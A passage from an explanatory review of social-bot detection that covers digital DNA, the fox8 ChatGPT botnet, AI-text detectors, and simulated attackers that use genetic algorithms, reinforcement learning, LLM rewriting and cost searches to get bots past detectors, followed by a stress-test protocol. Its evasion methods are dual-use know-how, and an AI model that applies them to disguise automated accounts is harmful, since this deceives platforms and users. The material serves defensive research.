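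Clustering methods group similar accounts without using labels. One version used 126 features, 95 of which described the text of tweets, and did no better than chance. Another used seven features covering links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. It did well, but only after Cresci's team replaced its original clustering algorithm, which had put every account into one cluster. So comparing accounts helps only if the comparison uses something the bots have in common and people don't.

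### Digital DNA

*DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (Cresci et al., 2016) proposes comparing accounts with one another. It uses the same strings of A (original tweet), C (reply) and T (retweet) as the compression features, but looks for long sequences of letters that many accounts share.

For example, the longest run that ATTTACA and CTTTACC share is TTTAC, which has five letters. Adding a third account, AATTTCA, shortens the longest shared run to TTT. For a group of M accounts, the program finds the longest run that at least k of them share, for every k from 2 to M. The length of that run, LCS[k], never increases as k grows.

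Among people, the length falls steeply almost at once, because few of them tweet, reply and retweet in the same order for long. Among bots that follow the same program, it stays high until k is close to the size of the group. A mixture of the two produces a long run shared by many accounts and then a sudden drop. The program calculates the change at each step,

LCS[k] − LCS[k−1],

and puts the boundary where the drop is steepest. It classifies the accounts that share the long run as bots and the rest as human, without any labelled examples.

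In the Rome mixture, the method caught 963 of 991 bots and wrongly flagged 18 humans. In the Amazon mixture, it caught 398 of 464 and flagged no humans. When the team used labels for half the accounts to choose the boundary, recall on the Amazon accounts rose from 0.86 to 0.96 and the Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.87 to 0.94.

Group-level detection can work where judging one account fails, because bots that share an operator and a purpose have to act alike at some point. An account that always retweets a politician looks like a supporter, but if 990 others do the same, it looks like part of a campaign. Cresci and colleagues describe another method, which compares the join dates and follower counts of everyone who took part in an activity, such as retweeting a post, with those of a normal group. It can show that the participants include fakes, but not which ones are fake.

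However, the comparison in the table gives digital DNA an advantage. The team labelled the bots by looking for accounts that behaved alike, so bots that didn't resemble the others were less likely to be in the data. The humans were a random sample of Twitter users, and a harder, more realistic test would separate the bots from the candidate's real supporters, who retweet the same posts.

Digital DNA also needs enough bots in the group it examines. When the team tested it on samples of 5,000 accounts in which 1% to 10% were bots, it performed worse the rarer the bots were. The team mostly intended the method for narrower groups, such as the followers of one account or the people using one hashtag.

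### Disguised or just unfamiliar

Cresci and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a new generation of bots engineered to mimic people. The same results could also occur if the detectors had not been trained on bots like these.

The effort operators put into the accounts supports the team's interpretation. They stole photos, wrote biographies and filled timelines with harmless posts that advertised nothing. The failure of clustering on 126 features also supports it, because that method had no training data that could be out of date. The bots' tweets resembled people's, often because the bots were retweeting people or quoting famous ones, so the clustering failed.

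A marketing firm that wants voters to see a candidate's posts needs real followers, and people are more likely to follow an account that looks like a person, so disguising the bots would have been worth the effort even if bot detectors hadn't existed. The operators also probably didn't build the accounts with these particular detectors in mind. On average, the Amazon accounts were opened in 2011 and the Rome accounts in 2012, before the 2013 detector and BotOrNot appeared. The operators could still have changed the accounts' behavior later, or been trying to avoid Twitter's own filters.

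Other results suggest that the detectors mainly lacked examples. In the LOBO experiment, a classifier missed nearly all the app-promoting social spambots until it was given 16 labelled examples, and then it caught most of them. If those bots had closely copied people's feature values, 16 labels couldn't have helped so much. The human accounts in LOBO came from outside Cresci-2017, where one yes-or-no question is nearly enough to separate humans from bots and any classifier could therefore look good.

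In the companion paper, Cresci's team simulated an operator shuffling the order of each bot's actions 1,000 times. The shared runs became shorter, but the bots still stood out from the humans because one kind of action dominated their strings, while the humans used the three kinds almost equally. This imbalance is visible in a single account, for example as its share of retweets, so a feature-based detector trained on these bots could probably have caught many of them without comparing accounts.

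On balance, the evidence suggests that the older detectors failed on these groups mainly because the bots were unlike the ones in the detectors' training data. It doesn't rule out deliberate evasion, which would be easier to recognise if researchers had watched the same bots before and after a detector came into use.

### Twelve years of promotional bots

The closest thing to such a study is *Bots Don't Sit Still* (Alzahrani, Beale and Hendley, 2025), which follows promotional bots on Twitter from 2009 to 2020. It uses 2.8 million tweets from 2,615 bots in public collections, which include purchased followers, spammers caught by decoys, and the Talnts and Amazon groups. For each of ten properties, the researchers counted the tweets that had it each year and fitted a straight line through the 12 totals. The table shows eight of the properties.

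| Type of post | Average change in the yearly total |
|---|---|
| With a link | +22,413 |
| With an image or video | +17,889 |
| Original tweet | +17,084 |
| With a hashtag | +14,712 |
| With repeated text | +8,790 |
| Reply | +3,866 |
| Retweet | +3,698 |
| With an emoji | +2,361 |

The totals combine all the bots, so they rise when more bots are active as well as when each bot changes. A few busy accounts can also dominate them, and the 151 Amazon accounts in the study wrote 39% of the tweets. The researchers also say they collected at most the latest 3,200 tweets from each account, which would leave out the early years of busy accounts and create an upward trend by itself. But the Amazon accounts average about 7,200 tweets each, so that limit can't have applied to all of them.

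The researchers also tested whether each series was stationary, meaning that its average and spread stay the same over time. The Dickey–Fuller test assumes that a series wanders without returning to a fixed level, and the data didn't contradict this for any of the ten features. The KPSS test assumes that a series is stable, and the data contradicted this only for retweets and emojis. With only 12 values per series, neither test can detect much. The results are inconclusive for the other eight features, although the researchers count all ten as evidence of change.

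Bots that first appeared in 2009–12 rarely replied to anyone and posted no videos. Those from 2013–16 were the most active of the three groups. They replied more often, and 57% of their posts contained links. Bots from 2017–20 used more images and a wider range of facial emojis.

The researchers then described each tweet by 18 yes-or-no features, such as whether it had several hashtags or an image, and calculated the correlation between each of the 153 pairs of features. The table shows how many pairs had at least a moderate correlation, positive or negative.

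| Bots first seen in | Moderate or strong | Weak or none |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–12 | 52 | 101 |
| 2013–16 | 92 | 61 |
| 2017–20 | 128 | 25 |

Tweets with several hashtags, for example, became more likely to include an image. This affects any classifier that combines features, because a combination that was typical of bots in 2010 may not be typical now. But stronger correlations also mean that the bots' posts became more regular, which should help a detector trained on recent examples.

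Alzahrani and colleagues see these changes as bot operators adapting their strategies, possibly in response to detectors. The data can't identify the cause because there was no human comparison group. Twitter itself changed over those 12 years, and people also began to post more images, videos and emojis. The link counts are also evidence against evasion. Total posts grew by about 24,600 a year, and posts with links by 22,400. Operators trying to avoid detectors that look for links would more likely have put links in a smaller share of their posts.

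Selection is another possible cause. Bots that lasted at least nine years posted less and repeated themselves less than short-lived ones, some of which had duplicate text in more than 70% of their tweets. Their operators may have learned to be careful, or Twitter may have removed the careless ones. All the accounts came from collections that other researchers had already labelled, so the study couldn't include bots that nobody had noticed.

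### The first large ChatGPT botnet

The bots in these studies mostly reused text from templates or copied it from people. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) documented an early botnet that appears to have written its posts with ChatGPT. They found it because its operator carelessly let the bots post some of ChatGPT's refusals, which often included the phrase "as an AI language model."

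A search for the phrase returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Among the others, the researchers noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three dubious news sites. They collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the botnet "fox8" after one of them.

The fox8 accounts used stolen selfies and, on average, had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts. Most were more than seven years old, and only about 3% of their tweets linked to the three sites. They posted a mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. The invented logistic model used earlier would give a bot probability of only 0.07 to a seven-year-old account with these averages, about 150 tweets and a link in every tweet.

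Botometer also missed almost all of the fox8 bots at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, whether judged by its overall score or any of its subscores. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the accounts' other features looked human too. The botnet's structure was easier to recognise. The average bot followed 13 others in the group, with much less variation than in people's follow networks. Two fox8 bots were also about 12 times as likely to have replied to each other as two accounts from a comparison group that had used the same phrase. Yang and Menczer suggest that these patterns could expose the botnet, but they didn't test a group-level detector on it.

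The researchers also tried two tools for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero gave near-zero probabilities even to tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI's classifier scored the bots slightly higher than humans on average, and with the best threshold it reached an F1 of 0.84 on an equal mix of bots and humans. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. The researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Some had posted only one or two very short tweets, and "thank you" and "amen" both scored over 60 out of 100.

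Nothing suggests that the operator of fox8 tested the accounts against Botometer. The operator let more than 1,200 refusals through, so they probably weren't checking the bots' output closely. Using a language model was a cheap way to produce replies and posts, and it happened to defeat detectors that had not been trained on such accounts. This search would have missed any operators who filtered out the phrase.

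### Newer detectors for AI-written posts

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested existing text detectors on fox8, along with new ones they had trained. To make training data, they gave language models the past messages of 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users and had the models reply to the same threads in each user's style. None of the detectors had trained on the fox8 accounts, so the test avoids the problem of training and testing on the same collection.

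| Detector | AUC for one message | AUC for one account |
|---|---|---|
| Five existing detectors | 0.54–0.62 | 0.67–0.86 |
| New, gradient boosting on language features | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| New, three fine-tuned language models | 0.71–0.72 | 0.94–0.99 |

An account's score is the average of its messages' scores, so even a weak detector improves with more messages. If the message scores were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging 20 of them would raise an AUC of 0.72 to more than 0.99. The best detector reached about 0.97 with 20 messages, probably because messages by the same author share some quirks. For a bot that rarely posts, the detector has far fewer messages to average.

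The result is encouraging, but Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to current bots. The fox8 bots used a 2023 model and revealed themselves as automated. In the team's own data, text was harder to detect when it came from a larger language model or from one that had seen how the user wrote in similar conversations. The human tweets in the fox8 test were also written years before ChatGPT. Many people now write with AI, and a text detector would flag them too. The team advises against using its detectors to ban accounts automatically.

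*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combines the scores of individual messages across users, time periods and topics to find small campaigns. The method recovered clear patterns when Grimme hid GPT-written campaigns in real message streams. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, it found signs of growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. No one knows which of those real accounts were bots, so the election results can't show how many the method missed or wrongly flagged. This lack of labels is one reason some researchers, including Katyal, simulate AI rewriting instead.

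Language models may also weaken group-level detection. Many older methods look for accounts that push the same text into a trending topic at the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of discussions on Telegram, describes such surface signals as easy to avoid with a language model. An operator can now generate 1,000 different versions of a message at almost no cost. Changing the wording doesn't hide the fact that the fox8 accounts still followed and replied to one another. An operator could stop accounts from interacting this way, but would lose the extra engagement.

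Platforms can see more of a bot network than outside researchers can. In August 2026, X said it had found a bot farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them posted about American AI and energy policy, so a researcher who collected posts on that debate would have seen at most 0.1% of the network. X says the campaign used text written by ChatGPT (24matins, 2026, *Sur X, 200.000 bots visaient le débat américain sur l’IA et l’énergie*). X's figures cover only the accounts it caught, so they can't be used to calculate its recall.

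A platform can also best distinguish bots that deliberately evade detection from those that are simply unfamiliar to the classifier, because it can watch what operators do after it introduces a countermeasure. In July 2026, X posted live updates for 24 hours on how chatbot spam was changing and how X was responding, according to Montti (2026) in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. Such updates are closer to direct evidence of adaptation than anything in the public datasets, but outside researchers would need the underlying account data to measure how often operators adapt.

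## Simulating an attacker before release

Changing a few of bot B's features was enough to get it past the logistic model. Before releasing a detector, a defender can run the same kind of test on thousands of accounts. A program takes bots that the detector catches, changes their features within set limits, and counts how many the detector then classifies as human.

If a test uses the same bots before and after the simulated attacker modifies them, any drop in recall must come from the modifications, not from the bots being unlike those in the training data. But the test can't show whether real operators would make those changes, and its result depends heavily on what the simulated attacker is allowed to do.

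### Evolving action sequences towards human ones

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2019) presents GenBot, a program that attacks digital DNA, the detection method that looks for long runs of actions shared by many accounts. GenBot is a genetic algorithm. It randomly changes and recombines a set of candidates and keeps a result only if it scores better than the one it would replace.

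GenBot evolves whole groups of artificial accounts, because digital DNA detection compares accounts in groups. Each account is a string of 2,000 tweets, replies and retweets. The program alters single actions, swaps accounts between groups and splices strings together. A group scores well if its accounts share runs of actions about as much as 3,474 real people do. After 20,000 rounds, the area under the curve measuring shared runs was within 3% of the human value. Earlier attempts, which resampled real people's sequences, had reproduced at best about half of the human area.

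The team then ran three detectors on a mix of some of the evolved bots and some of the humans. Two of the detectors were the clustering methods that Cresci's team had tested on social spambots in 2017.

| Detector | Bots | Recall | False positive rate | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Digital DNA | Evolved | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Clustering on 126 features | Ordinary | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
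| Clustering on 126 features | Evolved | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Clustering on 7 features | Evolved | – | – | −0.07 |

Digital DNA flagged 21% of the evolved bots and 20% of the humans, so it did about as well as chance. The results of the two clustering methods are hard to interpret, because an evolved bot has no text, links or hashtags and the paper doesn't explain what posts these methods analysed. The method with 126 features did poorly before the evolution and slightly better after it. The method with seven features scored −0.07 after the evolution, though it had done well on real spambots in 2017.

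The comparison also isn't a clean before-and-after test. For ordinary bots, the digital DNA figures match the 2017 results for the Amazon accounts, and the figures for the 126 features match those for the Rome accounts, but GenBot didn't start from either group.

Digital DNA's failure was also close to guaranteed, because GenBot optimised the same curve that the detector uses and compared it with the same collection of humans. An attacker who knows which curve the detector uses and has thousands of human timelines can copy it. The experiment doesn't measure how much copying the curve would interfere with a bot's task. The Rome accounts had to retweet a candidate within minutes, whereas GenBot's bots had no task. Cresci and colleagues point out that the algorithm could include such a requirement, but none of the experiments they report has one.

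The most useful finding for defence was that individual evolved bots used tweets, replies and retweets in almost equal shares and in nearly random order. The team measured this with normalised entropy, the entropy of an account's mix of actions divided by its maximum, which equals 1 when all three actions are equally common. The evolved bots averaged about 1 and the humans 0.8, roughly the value for someone whose actions are 65% tweets, 20% replies and 15% retweets.

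So bots that had escaped a group-level detector still stood out on a feature of the single account. The real social spambots had the opposite fault: one kind of action dominated their strings. A detector using entropy would therefore need to treat both very low and very high values as suspicious. The team didn't test how many evolved bots such a feature would catch, and it didn't rerun GenBot with entropy added to the score. A bot could probably match the human mix of actions easily.

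### A bot that learns to avoid removal

GenBot's bots faced no penalty for being detected. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee (2022), in *Socialbots on Fire*, simulated a bot that gathers followers on a network until a detector removes it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. The reward depended on how many people the bot's messages could reach and how long it stayed on the network.

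The bot has two learned policies, or rules for choosing an action. It uses one to choose whether to tweet, retweet, reply or mention someone, and the other to choose whom to approach. The detector is a random forest trained on nearly 15,000 real Twitter accounts, half of them bots. It reached an F1 of about 90% in five-fold cross-validation. The detector checks the bot after every 20 actions, and the bot has no access to the detector's inner workings.

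To model the network, the team collected the sharing patterns of 100 popular articles from early 2021, each involving up to 1,500 users. They trained the policies on artificial networks modelled on ten of these and tested them on the other 90. The simulated users follow simple rules. A message passes from one user to the next with a fixed probability. A user follows the bot after one interaction with it, though a popular user sometimes requires three. By the paper's formula, a user with 99 followers has a 90% chance of requiring three interactions before following a bot with 9 followers.

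The table compares the full system with bots that choose whom to approach in simpler ways. The last two columns are for a spreading probability of 0.25.

| How the bot chooses whom to approach | Bots that survived until everyone followed them | Average steps survived | Share of network reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 98% | 2,100 | 99% |
| Standard algorithm for maximising reach | 64% | 1,500 | 73% |
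| Most-followed users first | 56% | 1,200 | 63% |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 40% in staying undetected, close to the gap between 98% and 56%. However, all three bots in the table used the learned policy for choosing actions, so that figure compares one trained attacker with another. The experiment didn't include a bot that made no attempt to hide, so it can't show how much recall the forest lost to evasion. The bottom row is more worrying for a defender than the top one, because more than half of the bots with the crudest way of picking followers also escaped detection.

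The simpler bots did worse because they targeted popular users early. Winning over a popular user takes several interactions in a row, which distorts the bot's short history and gets it caught. The learned policy won over ordinary users first and approached influential ones later.

The forest was easy to evade despite its 90% F1, because the bot controls all ten of the forest's features by choosing its next action. These features are the numbers of tweets, replies and retweets, the average of each per time step, three ratios between them, and unique mentions per tweet. Counts and rates like these belong at the bottom of the 2013 robustness ratings. The forest doesn't use account age, followers, text or the follow network. Its high accuracy was measured on accounts that don't adapt to the detector, so it was little evidence of how well the forest would detect an adaptive bot.

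The simulation also makes evasion easier than it would be in practice, because everyone the bot approaches eventually follows it. Few of the accounts that a typical spammer follows will follow back. A real bot would need many more interactions to gain each follower, which would give the detector more data. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is narrow. They also chose not to test the bot on Botometer, to limit misuse, so nobody knows how it would do against a detector that uses account age or contacts.

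### Rewriting the posts and leaving the history alone

Katyal tested how much worse a detector would perform if language models made bots' writing useless as evidence. The test used the same 2,432 Twitter accounts from 2017–18 on which a random forest had performed far better with account-history features than with content features. Adding the content features to the account-history features raised the AUC only from 0.977 to 0.981.

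For the attacks, Katyal trained each forest on 70% of the accounts and changed the bots among the rest. In the rewriting attack, a script reduces the links, hashtags and mentions in each bot's sample tweet to numbers typical of humans, and also reduces capitals and repeated exclamation marks. In the replacement attack, the script leaves the text unchanged and replaces the bots' content features with values drawn from human accounts. The table gives the AUC.

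| Features used | No attack | Rewriting | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (12) | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history (24) | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

Katyal concludes that detectors should rely mainly on account history and use content as a secondary signal. That may be good advice, but the middle row isn't evidence for it. Neither attack changes any feature the history model uses, so its AUC could not have changed. The content model's collapse also follows from the design of the test, because bots given human values are indistinguishable from humans, which should drop the AUC to about 0.5. Katyal describes the result of 0.466 as well below chance, but with 314 bots and 416 humans in the test, random scoring would miss 0.5 by at least that much about one time in nine.

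The replacement attack would have the same effect on the history model if a script applied it to the history features, but an operator may not be able to make those changes to a real account. Katyal assumes that attackers can fill in profile fields however they like but can't rewrite an account's past. Yet 13 of the 24 "history" features describe the profile. Six record things such as whether the account has a location, a picture or a verified badge, and seven describe the spelling of its names. Retraining without either group lowers the AUC by only about 0.001, so these features matter little to the model's performance.

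Account age is the most important feature in the combined model, and the operator can't edit it. The next three are the number of accounts followed, the number followed per day, and the ratio of posts to likes, all of which a bot can change by following and liking more. The operator can also buy followers, and can get around the age feature by buying an old account. Katyal mentions this trade but leaves it out of both attacks.

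The accounts in this collection are another problem. Many of the humans were verified, and a typical one had about 9,800 followers, while a typical bot had about 175 followers and followed only 18 accounts. The forest may largely be separating well-known people from quiet bots, a dataset shortcut like the ones Hays and colleagues found. Account age could be another shortcut. The bots were 2.7 years younger on average, but well-known people may simply have joined earlier, and the bots' ages depend on how the collectors found them. X has sold verification since late 2022, so the badge no longer means what it did. Katyal recommends relying on it less but had no newer labelled accounts to measure the change.

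Katyal checked the history model on other accounts by scoring a public sample of 100 unlabelled TwiBot-20 accounts. Sixteen scored above 0.5, and the top-scoring accounts looked like bots, with handles ending in long strings of digits. But 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots, so if the sample has a similar mix, the model caught at most 16 of about 56.

### Attacks that use real language models

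Katyal acknowledges that the rewriting script leaves vocabulary and phrasing unchanged, so it probably understates what a language model could do. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used the language models ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B to disguise the bots in TwiBot-20. The models suggested accounts to follow or unfollow and rewrote the bots' posts. In one version of the rewriting, they revised the posts over several rounds, using a classifier's score as feedback.

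Under simulated attack, a detector that looks only at text fell from 75.5% accuracy to 64.9%. (The paper's table labels it BotPercent, but its starting figures match those the paper gives for RoBERTa, a different model.) BotRGCN, which also uses the profile and the follow network, started at 73.7%. Its accuracy fell to 70.2% at worst when only the posts were rewritten, and to 59.6% when only the follow lists were edited. Both changes together lowered it to 57.1%, barely better than labeling every account a bot.

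The follow list was a weaker point than the text, at least for this detector, and an operator can change it while losing little except access to the people the bot unfollows. Removing accounts from the list worked better than adding new ones. GPT-4 rated the rewritten posts as generally close to the originals in content, so the bots could probably still deliver their message. Feng and colleagues left follower counts and creation dates alone because a language model can't easily change them.

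Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a bot and a detector against each other in *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*. A language model wrote tweets for bot accounts from TwiBot-22, a larger successor to TwiBot-20, and was trained on the versions the detector scored as most human. The team then trained a new version of the detector on the bot's latest tweets, added it to the earlier ones, and repeated the cycle.

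The detector's F1 against each round's bot fell from 0.851 at the start to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550. Retraining improved its average performance across all versions of the bot, but the detector was always one generation behind. These F1 scores treat humans as the positive class, so they aren't comparable with most others in the field.

This experiment changed only the tweets. The detector's performance fell sharply even though it also had each account's profile data and follow network. In Katyal's data, by contrast, the account features made up for the lost text almost completely. How well they do so evidently depends on the detector and on how much the bots' and humans' profiles differed in the dataset, so a defender can't use Katyal's figure to predict results on another dataset.

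### Putting a price on evasion

In all these attacks, changes to an account are free. To measure how hard evasion is, a defender can assign a cost to each change and search for the lowest-cost combination that works. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents every possible version of an account as a node in a graph and every allowed change as an edge with a cost. In its toy example for Twitter bots, each step adds or removes one day of account age or one reply. The cost of the lowest-cost path to a version classified as human measures how robust the detector is for that account.

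An exact search is guaranteed to find the easiest way to evade the detector using the allowed changes. Faster searches may miss it, so the effort they report is only an upper limit on the minimum an attacker needs. A detector that withstands a faster search may still be easy to evade.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) simulated an attacker on about 3,400 Twitter accounts. The attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets at prices estimated from darknet markets. A fast search repeatedly picked the change that moved the classifier's score most for its price. With a budget of 1,000, the attacker got about 80% of the correctly classified accounts past the classifier, averaged over a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network.

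That share fell to 22% when the attacker refused to spend more than an account was worth. The team valued each account at one unit of money per follower, which is a crude guess. Even so, the drop shows how much assuming that only a budget limits the attacker can overstate the threat, since an operator who earns $5 from a bot won't spend $1,000 to save it.

The same study compared the full classifier with one trained without the features that the attacker could change, and every stress test should include this comparison. The full classifier was 77.5% accurate and the reduced one 77.3%, so dropping those features made the simulated attack impossible with almost no loss of accuracy. On the study's other two datasets, which concern payment fraud and home loans, dropping the changeable features lowered accuracy by 7 and 12 points, so a defender has to measure the loss each time.

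### A protocol for the test

The attacker's permissions and prices should reflect what an operator can do on the platform today.

| Features | What the simulated attacker may do | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Text, links, hashtags, biography, handle, picture | Change freely | Almost nothing, plus the reach lost by posting fewer links |
| Posts, replies, likes, accounts followed, timing | Change future behaviour but not past behaviour | Reach lost by slowing down or unfollowing targets |
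| Followers and engagement received | Buy | Market price, paid again whenever the platform removes the fakes |
| Verified badge | Buy, where the platform sells it | Subscription price |
| Account age, past posts, established contacts | Replace all at once by moving to another account | Price of an account with that history |

The test should include network features, even though operators find them harder to fake. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) reports that detectors using the follow network reached F1 scores of 60–70% on simulated bots with human-like networks, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. Part of that gap may come from differences between the datasets, but it is still reason enough to let the simulated attacker change its contacts.

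Simulated changes to an account have to be consistent with one another. For example, buying 1,000 followers also changes the following-to-follower ratio. The simplest way to keep the features consistent is to edit the account's raw data and recompute all of them. For the same reason, a simulated attacker who acquires an old account should get its whole history, not a six-year-old creation date combined with a new account's contacts.

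The test itself has six steps.

1. Set aside bots and humans that played no part in training, including a few whole botnets. Choose the threshold on other accounts, for example so that the detector wrongly flags 1% of humans, and then leave it alone.
2. Measure recall on the unchanged bots, separately for familiar and unfamiliar botnets. A low value on an unfamiliar botnet is a gap in the training data, because nobody has tried to evade anything yet.
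3. Give each bot a job that it must still be able to do, such as posting ten links a day or retweeting a given account within an hour.
4. Let the attacker search for the cheapest changes that get each detected bot past the detector. Run the search once with full knowledge of the model, to find how low the cost can go, and once with only the information an operator would have, such as which accounts get suspended.
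5. Repeat with several budgets and several kinds of attacker. *RoBCtrl* (2025), a study of attacks on network-based detectors, simulates three types of bot with different budgets because bots differ in how much effort they need to escape. Where a price is uncertain, use the lowest plausible one, since a detector that holds up against a cheap attack also holds up against the same attack at a higher price.
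6. Train a second detector without the cheap features and put it through the same test.

The results might look like this invented example, in which both detectors wrongly flag 1% of humans.

| Result | All features | Without cheap features |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, unchanged bots | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Recall after free changes | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Recall at $20 per bot | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Recall at $100 per bot | 0.10 | 0.25 |
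| Median cost of evading, among bots first caught | $8 | $70 |

The detector with all features is weaker once operators start to respond, even though it would do better in an ordinary test. Simulating an attacker shows the defender how much weaker it is. If most bots bring in less than $70 each, few operators would pay the $70 per bot needed to get past the detector with fewer features.

A report on the test should also give the price and date used for each cost, since the results can change if a platform starts removing fake followers faster. It should state how much reach the bots that evaded detection lost on average, because a spam bot that escapes by posting one link a day instead of 32 is a partial win for the defender. It should calculate precision at a realistic share of bots, such as 5%, and list recall separately for accounts with few posts, where Katyal's history model was weakest,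 with an AUC of 0.957 in the least active quarter.

Publishing all of this would also help bot operators. Feng and colleagues share their data and trained models only for research use. A defender could likewise publish the recall figures and costs without publicly releasing the modified accounts or the exact changes that worked.

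## Keeping a detector useful as bots change

Once a detector is in use, bot operators can see which of their accounts get blocked and change their methods. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time after X blocked the previous one. In posts that Montti quotes, Bier said X now responded to a new method within 12 to 18 hours. If all 40 methods had lasted that long, the spammer could still have posted for 20 to 30 days of the six months.

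This is one company's description of a spammer it had already noticed. The same posts said that X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Most of these accounts wrote about artificial intelligence to build an audience and attract paid promotions. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (The News International, 2026) quotes one user who thought "millions more" remained.

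### Monitoring drift

It is easier to measure how quickly detectors go out of date in malware detection. Some malware generates long lists of web domains through which to contact its controllers, and security companies train classifiers to recognise these domains. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three such classifiers on data from each year after their training data, up to 2025. The share of malicious domains they missed rose sharply as the gap widened. Models trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but got much worse within a year or two, so yearly retraining helped only briefly. Social bots may change faster or slower than malware, but a spammer who switches methods every four or five days would outpace any yearly retraining schedule.

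The cheapest way to watch for drift is to compare the features of current accounts with those in the training data, which requires no labels. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts a feature into ranges and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

Suppose that 50% of accounts used to post no links, 30% posted them in up to half of their posts, and 20% posted them more often. Bots make up 5% of all accounts, and all of them were in the last group. If every bot stops posting links, the shares become 55%, 30% and 15%, and the population stability index between the old and new shares is 0.02. Analysts usually treat anything under 0.1 as stable, so they would miss the change even though it involved every bot. The index is better at detecting changes that affect most accounts, such as people starting to post more videos.

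A detector can lose the data it needs even when the accounts haven't changed. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, ran a classifier based on account metrics until its data provider stopped supplying profile information. INACH's *Detecting the Undetectable* reports that this made the method almost impossible to use, and that in 2025 the network switched to measuring the entropy of accounts' behaviour, which doesn't depend on language or platform.

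If a detector starts flagging a smaller share of accounts, bots may have left or learned to evade it. Operators need fresh hand-labelled samples to tell which, but a small monthly sample contains too few bots to show a moderate drop in recall. Pooling several months of samples gives a steadier estimate but delays the warning. Operators can also keep permanent decoy accounts and measure the detector's recall each week on the bots they attract, though this covers only bots that approach strangers.

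### Retraining, and the bots it misses

New labels can quickly restore a detector's performance. In the LOBO experiment, 16 examples were enough for some botnets. But it is difficult to get examples of the bots that the detector misses.

Suppose a platform has 19,000 humans and 1,000 bots. Of the bots, 800 are of a familiar type and 200 are new.

| | Familiar bots | New bots |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 720 | 20 |
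| Missed | 80 | 180 |

If the operator retrains the detector on its own labels, 180 of the 200 new bots are labeled human in the training data. The next version will probably classify such accounts as human with more confidence. Leaving out all unflagged accounts avoids these wrong labels, but then only 20 of the 740 bots in the new data are of the new type. Those 20 are probably the ones that most resembled the old type, since that is why the detector caught them. In either case, recall measured on the caught bots would look excellent.

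Using the platform's suspensions as labels has a similar problem. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) studied trigger bots, which reply when someone posts a certain keyword. For a month in 2024, their decoy account posted pleas such as a request for help with a cryptocurrency wallet, and 2,647 trigger bots replied. Nine months later, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the malicious ones, depending on the type of scam. A researcher who labelled accounts by suspension would have recorded between 33% and 43% of the malicious bots as human.

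*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of retraining detectors, using data from a five-day experiment on an imitation social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots had learned through reinforcement learning to spread political messages while avoiding a random forest detector. Each day, the team retrained four detectors on accounts from the previous days and measured the change in F1 relative to a version that was never retrained.

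Detectors that learned from their own confident verdicts gained at most 2.9% and lost as much as 6.8%. Learning from only the correct verdicts gave gains of up to 17.4%. Learning from accounts that participants reported as bots gave gains of up to 20%, although one detector got worse on the second and third days, when there were few reports. The reports sometimes worked better than the correct verdicts, probably because they included bots that the detector had missed.

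La Gatta and colleagues say that retraining on user reports needs no true labels, but they weighted each report by the reporter's F1 score, which they calculated from the true labels. They acknowledge that a platform would have to audit its users' reports to get such weights.

Labelling a random sample of the accounts that passed as human takes more work but doesn't depend on who reports whom. In the example above, if the detector wrongly flags 1% of humans, about one unflagged account in 106 is a new bot. Finding 16 would mean checking about 1,700 accounts, or about 15 hours of work at the pace of Varol's annotators, assuming the annotators can recognise these bots.

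Some researchers try to avoid labelling new accounts. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* describes several methods, including AdaBot, that adjust a detector until its internal representation of new accounts resembles that of the old ones. These methods should help when the new accounts differ in topic or platform. They seem less suited to a new type of bot that looks human, because nothing in the unlabelled data shows that those accounts are bots.

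Retraining a detector changes the scores even of accounts that haven't changed, so researchers who compare bot shares between months need to know which version produced each score. Operators should keep old bots in the training data, since crude methods can return, and test every new version on an archive of past botnets.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

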